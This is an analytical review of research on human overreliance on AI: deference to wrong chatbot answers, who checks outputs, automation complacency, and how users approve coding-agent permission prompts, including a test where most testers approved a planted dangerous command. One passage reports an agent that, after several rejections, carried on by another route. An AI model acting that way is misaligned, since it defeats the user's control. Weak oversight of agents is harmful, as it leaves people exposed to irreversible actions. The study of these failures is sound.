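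When an AI's error is smooth and plausible, the user doesn't feel the doubt that would have made a check worthwhile. The user can then judge the answer only by the AI's average accuracy.

Average accuracy can be a poor guide to the next answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and close variants. The questions came from a pool that at least one model had already got wrong, so these are not error rates for everyday use. Still, a user who has seen a model answer a question correctly can't be sure it will do so again when the wording changes slightly.

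### Judging an AI without being told when it is wrong

To use the rule, a person needs at least a rough idea of *a*. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn this from experience. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the LLM argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation showed how much participants still relied on it.

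When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted well. They went along 67% of the time with the assistant that had always been right, and 21% of the time with the one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, they learned nothing useful about the consistently wrong assistant from four conversations with it. It persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right one, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

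In a trial run, undergraduates got 47% of the questions right, about the same as guessing, so they rarely knew enough to spot a bad argument. People asking about their own job would surely do better. But many people ask chatbots about the things they know least about, and outside an experiment there is often nobody to tell them afterwards whether the answer was right.

Feedback worked mostly by reducing trust. Reliance tended to be high in the early conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In another experiment, participants followed LLM advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, so it was reasonable to trust them less. Still, the results mean that people trust an LLM at first and have little reason to stop without feedback.

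*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The experiments used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions, and a fairly weak model called Step 3.5 Flash, so that the AI's answer was almost always wrong.

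In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was similar when the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines. The rate at which people declined then fell from 35% to 1%.

The second experiment also recorded confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, people got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 29.6. With AI, they got 10% right and rated their confidence at 75.9. Since accuracy fell, some participants must have given a wrong answer from the AI to a question they would have got right alone.

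A participant who was used to stronger models had grounds for deferring to the AI, even though its advice was nearly always wrong. Participants had no way of knowing that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail, and when the researchers tried the questions on stronger models, including GPT-5.5, those models were often right on all but the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the wrong advice rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool as an explanation. The first experiments also had no penalty for wrong answers, so honesty was the only reason to decline to answer. When later experiments added a ten-cent penalty, people with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

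The change in confidence is harder to excuse, because the AI gave no source and the question was about a detail that few people would have written down. A person who knows nothing about the turtle does get some evidence that it is green from reading so, but a careful user would have wondered how the AI could know. Very few people seem to have done so. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would be equally unguarded with an AI that is usually right.

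### What people do on the screen

While these experiments all record people's answers, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what people did while working on a task. They gave 77 people three kinds of task to do with an LLM: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word science article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They planted errors in the LLM's answers, such as wrong admission prices and a claim that matches are vital on the moon. A browser extension logged every click, scroll, copy and paste. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups whose members had let through unusually many or few errors.

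They describe five patterns:

- **Copying.** In the trip-planning task, people who let through many errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. Those who let through few did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- **Reading the task first.** Some people began by scrolling through the task page without touching the LLM. In the trip-planning task, this appeared only among people who let through few errors. One participant described starting with "a rough outline in my mind".
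- **Going back to the AI.** In the ranking task, the more reliant users returned to the LLM's list for each item they placed, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. The less reliant ones read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.
- **Rough or fine editing.** When summarising the article, the more reliant users moved quickly to an obvious place on the page and pasted in a long block. The others placed the cursor carefully and changed individual words.
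- **Hesitating and then accepting.** Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, wrote a follow-up question to the LLM and ended up accepting its errors.

The last pattern is the most informative because these people had doubts. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", which is the right objection to the matches. Another argued with the LLM and reported that "it convinced me". They took their doubts back to the LLM, which gave them more reasons for the same mistake, when a web search would have served them better.

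Liu and colleagues made this outcome more likely by instructing the LLM to defend its errors when challenged. A real chatbot sometimes corrects itself when a user objects, but it also sometimes abandons a correct answer, so its second answer is weak evidence of whether its first was right.

These patterns are clues at best. Participants had 15 minutes per task and were told to use the LLM, so the researchers acknowledge that some of the hurried copying may have been good time management. They also say they have too little data to build a reliable detector from these signs. The scores for the summary and the travel plan ignored underreliance, so a participant who rejected everything the LLM wrote would have scored well.

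### Ignoring advice that was right

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, counted both kinds of mistake in a real course setting. In autumn 2023, students at an American university spent the first half hour of some group study sessions on a short quiz, using ChatGPT-4 instead of their usual student tutors. The researchers analysed 315 conversations by 182 students, in subjects from physics to public health. For each conversation, they recorded whether the chatbot was right, whether its reply addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer was correct.

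In 212 conversations the chatbot was right and to the point, and in 56 it was wrong. (In the other 47 it was correct but beside the point, often because the student hadn't told it what the quiz question was.)

| | Student followed the advice | Student ignored the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant (212) | 131, of whom 65 answered correctly | 81, of whom 35 answered correctly |
| Wrong (56) | 30, of whom 17 answered correctly | 26, of whom 9 answered correctly |

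Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not over-rely on AI, because they ignored good advice and then failed in 46 conversations, but followed bad or irrelevant advice and failed in only 14. Ignoring correct advice was a common failure, and warnings about AI would make it worse.

But comparing 46 with 14 is misleading, because the chatbot gave almost four times as many right answers as wrong ones. The two failure rates were similar. Students ignored the advice and failed in 22% of the conversations where it was right and relevant, and followed it and failed in 23% of those where it was wrong. By the rates used earlier, underreliance was 38% (81 of 212) and overreliance was 54% (30 of 56). These students made both errors often, so their problem was telling which answers to use, rather than being especially trusting or suspicious.

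In the largest group of failures, 66 conversations, students followed correct advice from the chatbot and still got the question wrong. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy and received the right one, heat divided by temperature. The student then divided by 20, apparently the temperature in Celsius, instead of 293, the same temperature in kelvin. Being more sceptical of the chatbot would not have caught this error, because the student made it after receiving the correct formula.

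The labels also deserve some scepticism. An LLM, GPT-4o, assigned most of them, and it agreed with human experts in a little over 85% of a small set of test cases. Students who followed wrong advice reached the correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 50% for those who followed right advice. The first group had only 30 conversations, so the difference could be chance, but if the labels were accurate, students who followed right advice should have done much better. This may be partly because GPT-4o marked a whole conversation as wrong if it found a single wrong statement in it. Zheng and colleagues also use the student with the entropy formula as an example of following the advice, but describe that student as not having followed it.

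ChatGPT was less than a year old when the autumn term began, and these students were used to human tutors and trusted them. Almost half (87 of 182) consulted the chatbot on only one quiz question. Students who now use AI every week may show the opposite tendency.

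## Which people check and which do not

People in these experiments varied widely around the averages. In Shaw and Nave's second study, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. Schools and employers might want to predict who will let a wrong answer through, but the evidence on this is fairly weak. Researchers cannot randomly assign intelligence, trust or age, so nearly all the findings are correlations. A few researchers recorded what people did with wrong answers, but most asked people to describe their own habits.

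### Trust and thinking style

Shaw and Nave recorded participants' behaviour on the puzzles, then gave them short questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition, followed by a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. For each trait, the table gives the odds ratio for a person who scores one standard deviation higher. A ratio of 2 means the odds double, and a ratio of 1 means they stay the same.

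| Trait | Followed wrong advice (Study 1) | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong (Study 1) | Followed advice, right or wrong (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.47 | 0.36 | 2.51 |
| Need for cognition | 0.74 (could be chance) | 1.86 | 0.84 (could be chance) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.23 | 1.96 | 1.09 (could be chance) |

Only trust predicted following the chatbot's advice in both studies. People who trusted the chatbot more followed its advice more in general, and about half of that advice was wrong, so the result doesn't mean they were worse at judging answers. With an AI that is nearly always right, the same habit would cause few errors and prevent some underreliance. The questionnaire also came after people had used the chatbot, so some may have reported more trust because they had just accepted several of its answers.

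People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, got more puzzles right when the AI was wrong. This may be mainly because they saw fewer of the chatbot's errors, rather than because they checked its answers better. They opened the chat less often (odds ratio 0.65), and once they had opened it, they were not detectably less likely to follow wrong advice.

Fluid intelligence was associated with rejecting wrong advice in Study 1, but not with following less advice in Study 2. When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, all three traits predicted whether people surrendered or did what the researchers call offloading. Each standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of surrender by more than four, while each standard deviation of need for cognition or fluid intelligence cut them by more than half. But a case counted as offloading only if the person also solved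 the puzzle, so intelligent people may have done better partly because they are good at puzzles, which would help them less in spotting a wrong museum opening time.

Study 1 also measured the need for cognitive closure, a preference for firm answers over ambiguity. People who scored higher on it were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers (odds ratio 2.11), but the result was barely statistically significant, and Shaw and Nave did not measure the trait again.

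### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked about particular tasks, since a general questionnaire on trust misses how a person's trust in AI varies from task to task. The workers gave 936 real examples, such as drafting a report or looking up a fact. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically and rated, on a five-point scale, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

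The workers reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. The odds of reporting it were half as high for each additional point of confidence in the AI. If a worker had a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task, the chance would be about 43% with one more point of confidence in the AI. The odds were about 30% higher for each additional point of workers' confidence in their own ability to do the task, and 36% higher for each point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output.

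Workers who generally reflect on their work were also more likely to report critical thinking, with 68% higher odds for each standard deviation increase in this tendency. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for workers' confidence in the AI for the specific task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the task ratings had already captured the effect of general trust. A worker may reasonably trust a chatbot with grammar but not with a contract, so a single trust score may be a poor predictor of whether that worker checks a given output.

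These correlations are between self-reports, and people who consider themselves capable may also like to describe themselves as thoughtful. Lee and colleagues also counted setting a clear goal and rewriting a prompt as critical thinking, so the 59% does not measure how often people checked AI outputs.

Nobody scored the AI's output either, so it is hard to say how much the missing critical thinking mattered. By the rule in the previous section, people should check less when the AI is more likely to be right. One worker had ChatGPT make a passage more professional, a task the worker knew it could handle, and "just never thought about it". Not checking was probably fine in that case, but it was not fine for workers who believed that whatever the AI told them was true. Both kinds of worker would produce the same negative correlation between confidence in the AI and critical thinking.

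The workers' explanations also point to causes other than personality. While 83 of the 319 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said a task was too trivial to need critical thinking and 44 said they lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little left to think about the output. Eleven said thinking critically wasn't their job, including one who wrote marketing copy that colleagues would verify. Such a worker might check carefully in another job.

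Workers with more confidence in the AI were also more likely to say that it made evaluation easier, while those with more confidence in themselves were less likely to say so. This fits the idea that self-confident people put more work into checking, but self-confidence helps only when it is justified. In the income-prediction experiment by Ma, Wang and colleagues, people whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy made more errors of both kinds.

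### Why the findings on AI literacy conflict

People who know less about AI tend to be keener to use it, according to *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). In the paper's poll of 301 people, 64% predicted the opposite.

In one study by Tully and colleagues, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments. Each additional correct answer was associated with a score 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale of willingness to use AI. The reported statistics imply a correlation of about −.23, so test scores accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in willingness. The two highest points on the scale were letting AI write the assignment but fact-checking it, and submitting AI's work as written. The researchers could have compared students who chose these two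 options, but they averaged the whole scale into a measure of willingness, so the results don't show who checks AI's work.

In a survey of 401 online workers, those who scored lower on a different AI test reported using AI tools more often in the previous six months. Tully and colleagues also gave them a general knowledge test, and accounting for those scores left the link largely unchanged. This suggests that careless answering doesn't explain the link, because someone clicking at random would score badly on both tests and also claim to use several fairly obscure products.

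Some researchers argue that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. The best support comes from an experiment with 1,006 people that varied the tasks the AI would do. When the tasks seemed to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, people with lower AI literacy scores were more willing to have AI do them. When the tasks didn't, people with higher scores were more willing. The experiment measured literacy but didn't vary it, so something else may explain the differences between the two groups.

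People can find AI magical without believing that it is right. In another of the studies, people with lower AI literacy rated AI as less capable and feared it more, but were more interested in using it. They might check its answers less because they know less about its errors, or they might check more because they think it is less capable. Tully and colleagues did not measure whether they checked more or less.

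*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Fernandes et al., 2026) describes two studies, with 246 and 452 participants, that compared people's scores on logic problems with their own estimates. In the first, people using an LLM scored about three points above a normal baseline but overestimated their scores by about four points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but this pattern was much weaker or absent when people used an LLM. Participants with higher AI literacy also tended to judge their own performance less accurately. People who believe they have done well have less reason to look for errors, though misjudging one's score is not the same as failing to check.

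Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Students who used AI more reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking in their coursework. Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that the students universities consider well prepared were more prone to disengage.

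The analysis does not fully support that conclusion. Heavier AI use accounted for most of the association between these traits and disengagement, so the survey gives little reason to think that a confident student would disengage more than an unconfident one who used AI equally often. Because the survey was a single questionnaire, it also cannot rule out that students who already disliked effortful study turned to AI more.

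The figures for computer confidence are also hard to reconcile. In this kind of model, a trait's effect through use should equal the trait's link with use multiplied by the link between use and the outcome. The link between computer confidence and use was at most about 0.14, and the link between use and reflection was −0.66, so the effect should be no stronger than about −0.09, but the paper reports −0.17. The general pattern may still hold, but the size of this effect is doubtful.

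Experience with AI did not seem to protect students from disengaging. The links between trust, use and disengagement were not detectably different for students with more experience of AI or for those further into their degrees. The survey split fewer than 300 students into two groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

"Knowing AI" can mean understanding how it works, being used to it, or being able to judge its output, and this distinction could explain all three sets of findings. Understanding how AI works may make it seem less magical and so less appealing, as Tully and colleagues argue. Being used to it may increase both use and confidence, which would fit Choudhuri and colleagues' results and perhaps those of Fernandes and colleagues. Neither understanding AI nor being used to it necessarily involves practice in finding errors.

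### Four types of reliance

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) reports data that separate familiarity from skill. The survey covered 382 students at a public university in the mid-Atlantic United States, the same number as in Hossain and Nawmi's survey and probably the same students. Hossain assigned each student to one of four types according to which set of statements they agreed with most.

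| Type | How the student uses AI for writing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | For chosen purposes, verifying what it produces | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | For limited jobs such as outlining or rephrasing | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | As a partner, over many rounds of prompts | 30.4% |
| Dependent | To do the writing, with minimal revision | 4.5% |

Hossain's analysis scored students' combined AI literacy separately from how much they had used AI. A one-point rise in literacy, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about one-ninth the odds of being Dependent rather than Strategic, while a one-point rise in use was associated with nearly seven times the odds. These opposite associations could explain why studies that mix literacy and use disagree.

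These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the combined literacy score appears to include exposure. Its average, 4.48, is the average of the scores for core literacy (4.92) and exposure (4.03). If the combined score is indeed the mean of the two, the model can be rewritten to separate them:

- **Core literacy:** the coefficient is half of ln 0.11, or about −1.10, which means that each point cuts the odds of being Dependent to about a third.
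- **Exposure:** the coefficient is −1.10 plus ln 6.83, or about 0.82, which means that each point raises those odds about 2.3 times.

The two effects still run in opposite directions, but both are much smaller. The estimates are also imprecise because only 17 students were in the Dependent group. The same calculation for the larger Instrumental and Dialogic groups gives weaker links in the same directions. With each additional point of core literacy, the odds of being in these groups rather than the Strategic group fall by about 40% and 50%, respectively. With each additional point of exposure, they rise by about 75% and 65%.

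Some of the link between core literacy and the Strategic type comes from overlap in the questions. One literacy statement is "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content", and one statement for the Strategic type is about verifying facts in AI text. A student who sees themselves as careful would probably agree with both. The answers are self-reported, and nobody observed whether the students checked AI output.

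The Strategic type also seems to include students who avoid AI. Answering an open question, 13% of respondents said they refuse to use it on principle, and Hossain's scoring placed such students in the Strategic group. The paper states that every student scored at least 5 out of 7 on one type, but also that the refusers had near-zero reliance scores. These statements can't both be right. Either way, the Strategic share should not be read as the share of students who use AI and check it.

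Strategic students also had the lowest scores for writing quality and critical thinking. Hossain rightly argues that these scores measure how much AI contributed instead of how well the students wrote, so they aren't evidence that checking doesn't help. The statements asked how far students used AI to write well and think critically, so someone who wrote an excellent essay without AI would score low.

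*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) gives more reason to be cautious about self-rated skill. French middle-school students worked on a science task with an LLM, and their self-reports about generative AI and about their own metacognition predicted neither how they regulated their use of the LLM nor how well they did on the task. The distinction between familiarity and skill is plausible, but studies need to test it by looking at what people do with wrong answers.

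### Subject knowledge, age and experience

People who don't know a subject may want to check an answer but have nothing to check it against. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 workers, and 58 described obstacles to inspecting AI responses, such as lacking the necessary knowledge. One said it was hard to tell whether the AI was right on topics such as translation and mathematics. But a worker who directed concerts could see at once that the AI's suggested repertoire was too American for the local audience.

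The link between self-confidence and critical thinking is also indirect evidence about subject knowledge. Most workers described three tasks, so the comparison is partly between different tasks done by the same person. Workers seem to think more critically on tasks where they feel competent, although they can feel competent without being experts.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, fluent answers discourage checking, especially among novices. A 2024 review by Zhai and colleagues, cited by Hossain, also found that people with less subject knowledge were particularly likely to trust wrong advice.

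A better test would give the same experts flawed answers inside and outside their own field and record which ones they caught. Few such comparisons appear to exist, and the result is hard to predict. A cardiologist reading a chatbot's tax advice might be more careful than usual, or might trust their own judgment as much as they do in cardiology.

People can also check AI output using knowledge they look up. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 114 workers described comparing AI output with an outside source. A nurse who had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetes patients checked it against the hospital's guidelines. A less experienced nurse could have done the same if they knew the guidelines existed and could follow them.

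Evidence on age is thin. Lee and colleagues found no detectable differences between age groups in reported critical thinking, but only 28 of their participants were 45 or older and seven were 55 or older, far too few to draw conclusions about retired people. Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 63 French middle-school students and found that they often failed to recognise poor answers. Teenagers also know less about most subjects, so without adults doing the same tasks, the study can't show that youth was the reason.

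The effect of experience on checking may depend on whether users find out about the AI's mistakes. All 14 students Hossain interviewed had come across fabricated citations, and they mostly learned to verify by experimenting on their own. Some described going from depending on AI to using it more carefully over several semesters. One of them noticed that her grades were rising but said, "I wasn't actually learning anything."

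These are recollections from a few students chosen for their variety, and they seem to contradict Choudhuri and colleagues' finding that experience offered no protection. But both could be true if people learn to distrust a bad assistant only when they see the correct answers, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. A student who used a chatbot for three years without discovering a mistake would get used to accepting its answers, but searching the library for an article that doesn't exist could teach the student to check them.

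## How repeated use reduces effort and monitoring

People who get used to a chatbot may look for its mistakes less often, give up sooner on problems it can't help with, and come to find unaided work dull. Each of these changes can happen without the others, though people tend to call them all laziness. For example, someone who watches an AI closely may still abandon a difficult sum after a minute, and plenty of people do boring work with care.

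Researchers have studied these changes in separate experiments lasting from 15 minutes to a month, so evidence that people lose interest, for example, doesn't establish that they check less.

### Watching a system that keeps working

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on monitoring. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers recorded how often participants noticed them. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

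After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it does not prove that good automation makes people careless. Some people in the steady condition had automation that was consistently unreliable. People in this condition may have relaxed because the automation behaved the same way for 20 minutes, whether or not it worked well. Busy operators have an obvious reason to pay less attention to a system that never seems to change.

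Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person to watch the same screen may help less than expected.

A chatbot's uneven reliability should keep users alert, as changing reliability did in the flight simulator, but only if they find out which answers were wrong. Without that feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment didn't learn to distrust an assistant even when it was always wrong.

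### Approving what an agent asks to do

People who supervise coding agents have a job much like the one in the flight simulator. When an agent wants to run a command or change a file, it often stops to ask permission, and the user, who is usually busy with something else, clicks yes or no. The AI company Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts.

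That figure alone doesn't show that anyone is careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a user who reads each one carefully will also approve 97. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to object to some of what it proposes. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, and the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

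Even early in the session, 83% of testers approved a dangerous command. Perhaps they had learned to click through prompts long before the study, or had never read them. The share who didn't approve fell from 17% early in the session to 5% later, which looks like complacency or fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers all along.

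Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people do. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted. People working on their own code may well do better, but they would have to do far better for the prompts to offer much protection.

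Inattention is only one reason for approving a bad request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code is inside the script. A user who reads that prompt three times will be no wiser. (These are all cases that went wrong, so they can't reveal how often acting without asking causes harm.)

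Refusing can also seem pointless. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had rejected several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. The paper suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. An approval log doesn't record which of these is the reason, and they call for different remedies. Fewer prompts would help a tired user but not one who can't tell what a command does.

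Experienced users delegate more to AI. According to The Decoder's account of a February 2026 usage study by Anthropic, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to 9%. Some of them may have watched the work and stepped in when it went wrong instead of approving each step. That can be sensible, except where a single command can do irreversible damage.

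### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. They tested whether AI reduces persistence, which means continuing with a problem after it gets hard. One group worked through a series of problems with a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar, and the other worked without AI. The assistant already had each solution, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

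| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could stay in by copying the assistant's answers, which the control group couldn't do. After this rule and an attention check, the control group had lost 43 of its 163 members (26%) and the AI group only 6 of its 191 (3%).

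This could account for much of the effect. If 26% of the AI group should also have been excluded, about 44 of the 185 people who remained didn't belong there. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the other 141 must have solved 75% of them, about the same as the control group, and the effect disappears. If the 44 solved a quarter of the problems, the others solved 67%, leaving a gap of about seven points.

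Experiment 2 fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and basing the exclusions on those. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, 11.7% and 12.9%. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, in case the change of screen had disrupted people's work. With these changes, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, which was still statistically significant (p = .019) but small (Cohen's d = 0.20). The gap in skipping fell to 3 points, which chance could explain (p = .239).

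The third experiment used practice questions for the reading section of the SAT, an American university admissions test. Answers given in under five seconds counted as skips, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. The differences were larger than in Experiment 2, at 13 points for problems solved and 7 for problems skipped, but the estimates are rough because only 168 people took part.

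Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so the AI group's shortfall consists of extra skips and extra wrong answers. Each made up about half of it in all three experiments. In Experiment 3, for instance, the AI group's skip rate was 7 percentage points higher and its wrong-answer rate was 6 points higher. If giving up alone explained the shortfall, the wrong-answer rates should have been about equal.

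#### Who gave up

At the end of Experiment 2, people in the AI group said how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group (no assistant) | – | 77% | 7% |

The extra skipping came from people who had asked the assistant for direct answers. But they chose to use it that way, so this comparison wasn't randomized. People who wanted to finish quickly would probably have asked for answers and also skipped problems later.

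Liu and colleagues reply that the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start. This is some evidence that the groups were similarly skilled, but very little evidence that they were similarly persistent, because hardly anyone skips an easy problem. The reported changes imply that the direct-answer and control groups each skipped only about 1% to 2% of those problems.

People who had the assistant but never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group, which also worked without AI. The assistant can hardly have caused that 12-point advantage. More likely, people who choose not to use it are keener or better at fractions. The direct-answer group scored 12 points below the control group, and differences between the people in each group could be large enough to explain that gap too. The 6-point difference between the full randomised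 groups is a safer estimate of the assistant's effect.

#### Practice, annoyance or a new idea of effort

Practice could explain even that figure. The control group had just worked through 11 fraction problems by hand, while most of the AI group had not. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared in the earlier set. People who had practised would find the final problems easier and have less reason to skip them, so skipping isn't quite the pure measure of motivation that Liu and colleagues take it to be. This objection applies less to the reading experiment, since five practice questions probably don't improve anyone's reading much.

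Liu and colleagues suggest two psychological causes. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect tasks to take seconds, which makes ordinary effort feel excessive. They may also miss the chance to discover what they can do alone, and so give up on problems they could have solved. Both are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. People may just have been annoyed to lose the assistant. The control group lost a sheet of worked examples, but that loss isn't very comparable, because the examples had never done the work for them.

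None of this measured checking directly. But checking an answer often means redoing part of the problem, so someone who gives up on a fraction problem after a few seconds seems unlikely to verify one that an AI has already worked out. Researchers could test this fairly easily by leaving the assistant in place and having it make a mistake on the last problem.

### Less interest in working alone

People can keep putting effort into a task and still enjoy it less. Fortune (2025) reported on a paper in *Scientific Reports* about intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake. In four experiments, about 3,500 people did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both without AI.

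*Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (2025) is the researchers' own summary, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership. It reports that when people moved from AI-assisted work to a different task without AI, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by an average of 20%. People who had worked alone throughout stayed fairly steady. The AI did improve the work, making performance reviews longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone.

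An 11% fall is modest, about half a point for someone who started at 5 on a seven-point scale. It came when people switched to solo work, so it doesn't mean that they were bored while using ChatGPT.

The researchers say that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones, and leaves people feeling less in control of the result. But loss of control can't fully explain the drop in motivation, because motivation fell when people returned to solo work, just as their sense of control came back. A contrast effect fits better. Writing the next email from scratch may feel tedious mainly because the last one took a minute with AI.

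In some studies, however, AI tools raised students' motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (2026) describes several, including one of Iranian students learning English with ChatGPT and an eight-week programme for language learners at Chinese universities. In the Chinese programme, the tools seemed to work by increasing students' sense of control and reducing their anxiety.

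The two sets of results don't really conflict. A nervous language learner may well be keener to study with a patient AI assistant, while an office worker who has just lost access to one may be less keen to write the next email. Researchers would need to measure the language students' motivation again without the tools to find out whether it also fell.

How people use the AI probably matters too. Lee, Yin and Jia (2026) conclude that its psychological effects depend on how it fits into the work, and that active collaboration may preserve people's sense of agency and competence. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) warns that a passive role in the early, creative stages of a job can lower satisfaction and the quality of the work. Stronger writers may suffer more when left out of those stages, perhaps because they have more to contribute.

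### A month of judging the news

Almost all the evidence so far comes from one or two sessions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks, with sessions at the start, midpoint and end. In each session, participants first judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and finally judged some new items alone.

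With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average. Their unaided accuracy also changed between the first session and the last.

| Unaided judgments | Change from week 0 to week 4 | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of a session, before using AI | −6.8 points | Yes (p = .127) |
| At the end of a session, just after using AI | −15.3 points | No (p < .001) |

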